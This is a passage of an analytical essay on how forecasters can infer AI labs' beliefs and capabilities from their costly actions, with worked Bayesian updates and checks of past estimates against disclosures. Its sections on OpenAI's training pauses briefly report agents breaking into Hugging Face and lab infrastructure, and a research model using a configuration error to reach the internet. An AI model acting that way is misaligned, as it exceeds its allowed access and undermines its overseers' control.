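*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this problem more generally. In its model, people differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can make themselves look good. As the rewards for looking good rise, people's actions reveal more about how easily they can do so and less about how they would act if nobody were judging them. New observers can also make an action less informative for existing ones. Labs' safety decisions may have become harder for regulators to interpret in 2026 because future shareholders were watching too.

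### Beliefs can be wrong, and organisations may not have one

An action shows at most what the actor believes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI had tools that could have detected what the agents intended to do, but 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted it had not used them because it underestimated the system. The decision to test without those tools reflected OpenAI's sincere belief that the system was less capable than it was, so an outsider who relied on that decision would also have underestimated the system.

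A company may also act in a way that matches no one's beliefs. If half of a lab's directors expect AI to take over research within two years and the other half expect this to take ten, they may compromise on a budget that makes little sense on either view. Contracts can also make spending lag behind beliefs. Anthropic's payments to Amazon in 2030 will partly reflect what its managers expected when they signed a ten-year deal in 2026. And a lab may keep hiring summer interns out of habit for a year or two after they have stopped being useful.

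### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab's managers believe AI will do most of the lab's research within two years. The chief executive then makes this prediction in an interview. Chief executives often make such predictions, so the forecaster gives the statement a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the probability rises to 27 percent.

Next, the lab closes a profitable consumer product and gives the product's chips to research agents. The forecaster thinks this was 60 percent likely if the managers believe the claim and 10 percent likely if they don't, which is a ratio of 6. The odds that they believe it are now 1/4 × 1.5 × 6 = 2.25, a probability of 69 percent.

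But the product may also have been facing lawsuits. Suppose there was a 29 percent chance that the lab would have closed it for that reason alone. Closure then becomes 72 percent likely if the managers believe the claim and 36 percent likely if they don't. The ratio falls to 2 and the final probability to 43 percent. Even a fairly unlikely second motive makes the closure much weaker evidence, because it more than triples the chance of closure if the managers don't believe the claim.

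These probabilities are about what the managers believe. Suppose that when managers believe AI will do most of the research within two years, they are right half the time, and that when they don't believe it, it happens a tenth of the time.

| Evidence | Managers believe it | It happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% |
| Claim | 27% | 21% |
| Claim and action, with no other motive | 69% | 38% |
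| Claim and action, with a possible second motive | 43% | 27% |

An action can also contradict the claim. If the lab instead rented many of its chips to a rival, and the forecaster thought managers were three times as likely to do this when they don't believe the claim as when they do, the probability would fall from 27 percent to 11 percent.

### Investors' money and sales teams

The third premise is often false for large capital projects. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $50 billion if AI improves quickly and nothing if it doesn't. Investors who pay the whole cost and keep 95 percent of the earnings need about a 21 percent chance of success to break even. A founder who pays nothing and keeps 5 percent can expect to gain however small the chance is. The project is therefore better evidence of the investors' beliefs than of the founder's, and the investors usually know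 less about unreleased models.

However, most founders' wealth is in their companies' shares, and a company that signs contracts it can't pay for may go bankrupt. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion would be reckless if its managers expected sales to stay flat, but managers could justify them without expecting AI to automate research.

Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that could do all or nearly all AI research without human help. Yet almost a third of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026 were in sales and related work. A sceptic might conclude from this hiring that Anthropic's managers didn't believe the prediction.

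The sceptic's inference is weak because salespeople pay for themselves quickly. If a new one earns back the cost of hiring within nine months, the hire makes sense even to managers who expect everything to change after a year, and the profit can pay for research compute. Denain and Hutcheson also suggest that customers were struggling to make full use of the labs' products and needed help. Investments that take longer to pay off would be better evidence of what managers expect. About half of Anthropic's sales openings were outside the United States, and a business in a new country can take years to become profitable. These openings are some evidence that the managers were also planning for a future in which AI changes the economy more slowly.

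### Withholding a profitable model

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not intend to release to the public and that only selected partners could use. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, published at the University of Maryland, calls this unusual. Anthropic needed revenue to pay for compute, and it gave up sales for as long as it restricted the model. The restriction is easier to explain if Anthropic's managers really thought the model was dangerous.

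But Anthropic may have lost less than it seems. A very large model is expensive to run, and a company short of chips might not have been able to serve many customers anyway. The restriction also brought publicity and made the model harder for rivals to copy. Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards, so the restriction mostly delayed the revenue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the June release "deliberately more conservative". The safeguards are better evidence of caution than her remark, because they also block some work that customers would pay for.

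Companies' releases of language models are one of CSET's three case studies of costly signals in AI. An early example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. Like government requests for limited releases, such signals are less informative once they become routine. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article about several companies that now restrict their strongest models, including GPT-Rosalind.

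### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case of a lab slowing its own work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran the agents' code during training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted Astra to more secure research environments.

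OpenAI explained all this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

Outsiders can check part of the claim about cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the compute cost of investigating the Hugging Face break-in at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or about $45 million a day, so even the higher figure is only about eight hours of spending at that rate. The estimate leaves out engineers' time and the delay to Astra, which probably cost far more.

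OpenAI also kept using most of its chips. In the week after 7 August, other models used most of the compute that Astra-class models lost. OpenAI's percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell from about 25 percent to 11 percent, while the total amount of that work fell by only about 2 percent. The first restrictions, on 20 July, were more disruptive and sharply reduced compute for reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their experiments.

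One reason to take the pause seriously is that OpenAI delayed its most important product while competing with Anthropic for customers. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) describes the pause as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's new monitoring also kept using compute after the pause. OpenAI estimated that it used about 20 percent as much as the models it monitored, which would be a lot of compute to use only for publicity. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases.

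Sceptics have several other explanations for the pause. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and another serious incident could have ruined the sale. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort was sincere, but told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also partly following its safety framework, which 杨 notes requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the "critical" level. A commenter on *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* pointed out that OpenAI had paused only some of its training, and only for two weeks.

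Both sides are partly right, because the pause bears on several questions. The restrictions of 7 August were strong evidence that OpenAI had found unusual hacking ability in its tests, since labs had rarely, if ever, slowed a model for that reason. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench later supported this. The shutdown on 20 July was much weaker evidence of capability, because almost any company would shut down a system after a break-in.

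The pause was also weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted AI progress in general to slow down. OpenAI moved the chips to other models and released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

OpenAI paused again that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* reported it as the second pause in three months. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The second pause makes it less likely that the first was a one-off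 gesture before the share sale. It also suggests that pauses were becoming OpenAI's normal response to a security failure. If so, a third pause would reveal less about the model involved.

Anthropic's pause adds less evidence than it seems to. Both companies had just had incidents with agents and were preparing to sell shares. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused both pauses. A forecaster who treated the pauses as independent signs of dangerous models would count these shared causes twice.

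### Would labs behave differently if they believed their own timelines?

The LessWrong essay *If the superintelligence were near fallacy* gives reasons why a company about to build superintelligence might still sell advertisements, add shopping features or offer shares, which are popularly cited as evidence against short timelines. Labs need ever more money to train models, and most investors want to see revenue. The managers may also be unsure about their own predictions, so they prepare for a future in which AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

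Preparing for slow AI progress can be cheap. Suppose a company could build an advertising business for $100 million, and it would earn $5 billion if progress were slow and nothing otherwise. Building it would be worthwhile if managers thought there was more than a 2 percent chance of slow progress. The advertisements therefore show only that the managers aren't completely certain progress will be fast. They may also reflect outdated views, since a product launched this year results from decisions made last year or earlier.

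People who cite the advertisements as evidence against short timelines have good reason to distrust technology companies' predictions. The essay itself mentions that Elon Musk promised for ten years that self-driving cars were imminent, and that the investor Vinod Khosla predicted in 2017 that radiologists would be obsolete within five years. Readers also objected that past trends may not continue and that developers can game benchmarks. Even if the advertisements are weak evidence against short timelines, those timelines could still be wrong.

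If the essay can explain labs' heavy spending by racing and their ordinary products by caution, almost any behaviour fits the claim that they expect superintelligence soon. To be testable, the claim has to make some actions unlikely. For example, a lab that expected the first company to automate research to win everything should be reluctant to supply a competitor with compute. SpaceX rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May 2026. It may have needed the money or had enough chips elsewhere, but the deal is better evidence that SpaceX doesn't expect this than advertisements would be.

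### When inaction is evidence

Inaction is informative if the actor would probably have acted had the hypothesis been true, and if outsiders would have noticed. For an action that outsiders would certainly see:

ratio for inaction = (1 − probability of action if true) ÷ (1 − probability of action if false)

In the worked example, the lab had a 60 percent chance of closing the product if its managers believed the claim and a 10 percent chance if they didn't. If the lab keeps the product open, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, and a 20 percent prior falls to 10 percent. A rarer action, such as giving up the company's whole consumer business, might have probabilities of 10 and 2 percent. Seeing it would be strong evidence, with a ratio of 5, but not seeing it has a ratio of 0.92 and lowers a 20 percent prior only to 19 percent.

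Outsiders may also mistake secrecy for inaction. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI seemed to be the only leading lab that had paused. If outsiders learn of only half of such actions within the relevant period, not hearing of one is much weaker evidence that it didn't happen than if they learned of them all.

Some labs may not need to signal their capabilities. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) models a labor market in which some employers can partly judge workers' ability for themselves, so some able workers skip the education that would signal their ability and work for those employers. Similarly, a lab that has already shown its results to government testers might see no reason to signal publicly.

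Competition is another reason for inaction. A lab that stopped training while its rivals continued would lose its position without making the world much safer, so a lab's decision to keep training is poor evidence that its managers think the danger is small. Refusing to join an agreement that bound every lab and let each check the others would be much stronger evidence, because competition would no longer explain the decision.

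### A procedure for updating

A forecaster can apply this in five steps. OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a useful example because it has a date. OpenAI's earlier target was an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says it met that target by its own measurements.

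**1. The forecaster writes down the hypothesis and the expected actions.** A testable hypothesis is "OpenAI will report by 31 March 2028 that it has met the target". Before looking for the evidence, the forecaster lists what OpenAI would probably do if the hypothesis were true and what it would probably do if it were false, as in the indications and warning method.

**2. Assign the probabilities.** The invented figures here cover the period to the end of June 2027.

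| Action | If OpenAI will meet the target | If it will not | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops hiring junior researchers | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
| Moves much of its compute from products to research agents | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Signs more long-term compute contracts | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Postpones the target in public | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 1.4 |

**3. Adjusting for shared causes.** If OpenAI stopped hiring juniors and also moved compute away from products, multiplying the two ratios would give 7.5. But a shortage of money could cause both, so the forecaster should ask how likely the second action was given the first. If that probability is 60 percent assuming OpenAI will meet the target and 40 percent assuming it won't, the second ratio is only 1.5 and the combined ratio is 4.5. Starting from 50 percent, the forecast rises to 82 percent instead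 of 88.

4. Forecasters should record the forecast's date, its probability and the reasons for each ratio. Without a record, they can easily overestimate how confident they were in what turned out to be true.

**5. Scoring the forecast.** A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 69 percent scores 0.10 if the event happens and 0.48 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 43 percent scores 0.32 if it happens and 0.18 if it doesn't.

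A forecaster can learn little from one score, but one who keeps records on many companies and events can also check the ratios. If actions assigned a ratio of 6 turn out to be only twice as common when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the forecaster should use 2 for similar actions in future.

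## How accurate have such estimates been?

Nobody can check an estimate of a hidden quantity until the true value comes out. The true values for Anthropic's finances began to come out on 28 September 2026, when Reuters reported figures from the company's confidential prospectus. Anthropic published a version of the prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

### Money

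Before the filings, outsiders relied largely on leaks to the technology news site The Information. From figures leaked in December 2025, Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its compute spending at $6.8 billion. The figures in the prospectus were nearly $4.6 billion and $7.33 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Anthropic had also reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and it spent $5.6 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

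The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's accounts public, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion. OpenAI had projected $12.7 billion.

In the table, a ratio below 1 means the earlier figure was too low. The last row is Epoch AI's projection for the largest cloud companies.

| Quantity | Earlier figure | Disclosed figure | Ratio | Inside the stated range? |
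|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion (December 2025) | Nearly $4.6 billion (September 2026) | 0.98 | No range given |
| Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion (December 2025) | $7.33 billion (September 2026) | 0.93 | Yes, $5.7–8.2 billion |
| Anthropic's total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion (December 2025) | $12.65 billion (September 2026) | 0.77 | No range given |
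| Anthropic's compute spending, second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion (by September 2026) | $5.6 billion (October 2026) | 1.07 | No range given |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $12.7 billion (2025) | $13.07 billion (2026) | 0.97 | No range given |
| Cloud companies' capex, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion (February 2026) | $156.1 billion (by June 2026) | 0.99 | No range given |

The one large error probably came from accounting. Epoch AI had calculated Anthropic's expenses by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to its revenue. But the projection used EBITDA, a measure of earnings that excludes depreciation and, at many companies, share-based pay. The prospectus showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The leaked figure may have been accurate as an EBITDA projection but was too low as an estimate of the operating loss.

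The close matches mainly show that the leaks were reliable. The reporters seem to have had Anthropic's own figures, so we can learn little from the comparison about how well outsiders can infer a number from indirect evidence.

Outsiders' estimates were less accurate without a good leak. Figures published in 2025 for Anthropic's 2024 revenue ranged from $200 million to $1 billion. The twelvefold growth reported in the prospectus implies about $380 million, which is within that range, but a fivefold range is too wide to be of much use.

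Projections also had larger errors than reports of the recent past, even when insiders made them. Early in 2025, Anthropic expected revenue of $2.2 billion for the year, less than half of what it earned. Early in 2026, Epoch AI extended the revenue growth rates of Anthropic and OpenAI and found that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. Epoch AI called this an aggressive forecasting method, and both companies reportedly expected slower growth. Anthropic was ahead by September at the latest, so the extrapolation was more accurate than the companies' expectations.

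Anthropic's public statements about its current revenue were accurate. In May 2026 it said its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $46.4 billion.

Official figures can also change. The confidential prospectus put Anthropic's computing commitments at a minimum of $518 billion, the October version listed contracts worth $630 billion, and the November filing gave $895.4 billion, though the totals don't all cover the same contracts. An estimate of $700 billion would have been 35 percent too high in September and 22 percent too low in November.

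### Computing power

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published counts of their chips, so outsiders can check estimates of their computing power only indirectly. Anthropic's filings allow one check. The research firm Sacra reports that the company spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves about $2.95 billion of the year's total for the last quarter. The 2026 figures imply about $3.35 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic was therefore spending roughly $1.4 million an hour at the turn of the year.

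At the 2025 price for three-year contracts, $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that spending would pay for 0.9 to 1.1 million of them. Epoch AI, working mainly from electricity, estimated 1.19 million, with a 90 percent range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The spending-based estimate is within that range, but Epoch's central estimate may be 10 to 30 percent too high unless Anthropic paid less than the usual price.

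Meta's case is less reassuring. The company forecast that it would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Epoch AI later estimated 829,000, with a range of 658,000 to 1.05 million, which excludes Meta's figure. Its estimate for Nvidia chips alone was almost exactly 600,000. Meta may have bought more chips than it planned, or the estimate for its AMD chips may be too high. A company's forecast is a poor test of an estimate because the company can change its plans.

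Training runs are even harder to estimate. An estimate based on Meta's whole cluster of 100,000 chips would have been about three times too high for its largest disclosed run.

### Inferences that failed

Outsiders can correctly infer that a company is developing a product that it never releases. In 2015 reporters concluded from Apple's recruitment of car and battery engineers that it was building an electric car. They were right, but Apple cancelled the project in 2024 without ever selling a car. The same could happen with the devices and robots that analysts have inferred from AI labs' job postings. Even products that companies have announced may never be released, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

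Inferences about strategy can fail more completely, as with the newsletter article that suggested OpenAI had largely finished its research phase.

Rumours about releases are often partly right too. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model called Orion by December. Altman called this "fake news". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, about two months later than The Verge had reported.

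It is hard to tell how often such inferences fail, because correct guesses get attention when the product appears, but there is no set date for judging a guess wrong. If a lab hasn't released a predicted product two years after advertising for engineers, the product may be late or cancelled, or the lab may never have planned it.

### Capabilities that surprised insiders

Some errors have nothing to do with secrecy, because people inside AI companies made them too. They misjudged ChatGPT's success, for example. Shlegeris adds in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American labs. Their detailed knowledge of their own models was little help in judging a rival in another country.

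Insiders also misjudge what their rivals know. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. Shlegeris had heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. An OpenAI employee asked about the company's lead could therefore have honestly underestimated it. This is one reason Shlegeris valued inside access at only 2.5 months of foresight.

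### Eighteen months of forecasts

The widest comparison of insiders' and outsiders' forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's account, a reader who took their "six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have done well.

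The METR time horizon in the table is the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
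| METR time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

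Todd's forecasts for the two tests were well above most other people's but still far too low. For two of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside the predicted range, both times because progress was faster than expected. Forecasters generally underestimated what models could do and how much they would earn, but most, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by then.

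Todd's ranking fits the idea that private information helps, since the people with the most of it came closest. But leaders also influence the outcomes they predict, so part of their accuracy may come from carrying out plans they had announced. For example, a chief executive who says a model will be ready by June can give the team more chips to meet that date.

Leaders also have a motive for optimism, and optimists look well informed whenever progress is fast. Leaders who always say a breakthrough is six months away, whatever they know, will seem only a little hasty if it usually takes a year, but foolish if it takes five. Progress was fast during Todd's 18 months, and the same speed-up affected all the questions, so they count as far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

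Some people did well without current access to a lab. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, was among the most accurate. Events moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. But it underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Todd blames the low forecasts on two mistakes, neither of which came from a lack of secret information. One was giving too little weight to the faster trend in public benchmark scores since 2024. The other was misreading those scores: on a test that few models can do, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score can be closer to a high one than it looks. Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

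A better test of whether private information improves forecasts would compare lab leaders' forecasts about their own labs with their forecasts about rivals. If private information helps, leaders should predict their own labs' results much more accurately, particularly on questions they can't influence, such as how a finished model will score on a test written by someone else.

### The automated research intern

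OpenAI's target of an automated research intern by September 2026 shows that judging whether a target was met can depend heavily on who measures the result. Altman set the deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In March 2026 the goal was an "autonomous AI research intern" able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days, as Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements".

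The September definition kept the same task length but described the work as "under human direction", which suggests more supervision than "autonomous" does. The new wording fits OpenAI's data better, since its agents had often needed a person to step in on longer tasks.

The definition also doesn't specify a success rate. It could cover both a system that completes 30 percent of such tasks and one that completes 90 percent, but a lab would use the two systems very differently.

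A forecaster who bet that OpenAI would announce success on time was right, but it is less clear whether one who bet on a particular level of ability was right. Suppose OpenAI was 95 percent likely to announce success if its system met a strict standard and 60 percent likely if it met only a loose one. The announcement then favors the strict standard by a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so a forecaster who gave that standard a 40 percent chance should raise it to 51 percent.

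*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI presented the result, its chief scientist also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. This makes the claim somewhat more credible, but outsiders still can't repeat the measurement. OpenAI could make its next target, an automated researcher by March 2028, testable by publishing sample tasks and a pass mark in advance.

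### Accuracy by type of quantity

Financial estimates have the best record, partly because auditors eventually produce a figure to compare them with. Even the labs have no such figure for AI's effect on the speed of research.

| Type of quantity | Error in the cases above | Quality of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent or earned | Usually under 10%; 23% where accounting differed | Good |
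| Money a year ahead | Up to a factor of two | Good |
| Computing power | Perhaps 10–30% for Anthropic | Indirect, and it depends on an assumed price |
| Release timing | About two months for Orion | Exact dates, but few people record failed rumours |
| Capability | Forecasts of test scores too low by a factor of two or more | Good for released models, poor for others |
| Research speed-up | Unknown | METR and Anthropic both estimated about 2 in autumn 2026, from much of the same data |

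These cases are not a random sample. Anthropic published its accounts because it was successful enough to sell shares, and a lab that fails quietly may never do so. Models that labs keep to themselves, such as Anthropic's Model 2, seldom get a public test.

Estimates that can be checked against later disclosures may look much more accurate than estimates as a whole. Suppose outsiders make 40 estimates about money, with a typical error of 5 percent, and 60 about unreleased models, with a typical error of 50 percent. Later disclosures settle 30 of the money estimates but only three of the model estimates. The average error is 9 percent in the settled cases and 32 percent across all 100. A forecaster who wants an error range for an unreleased model should therefore use only settled estimates of unreleased models, however few there are.
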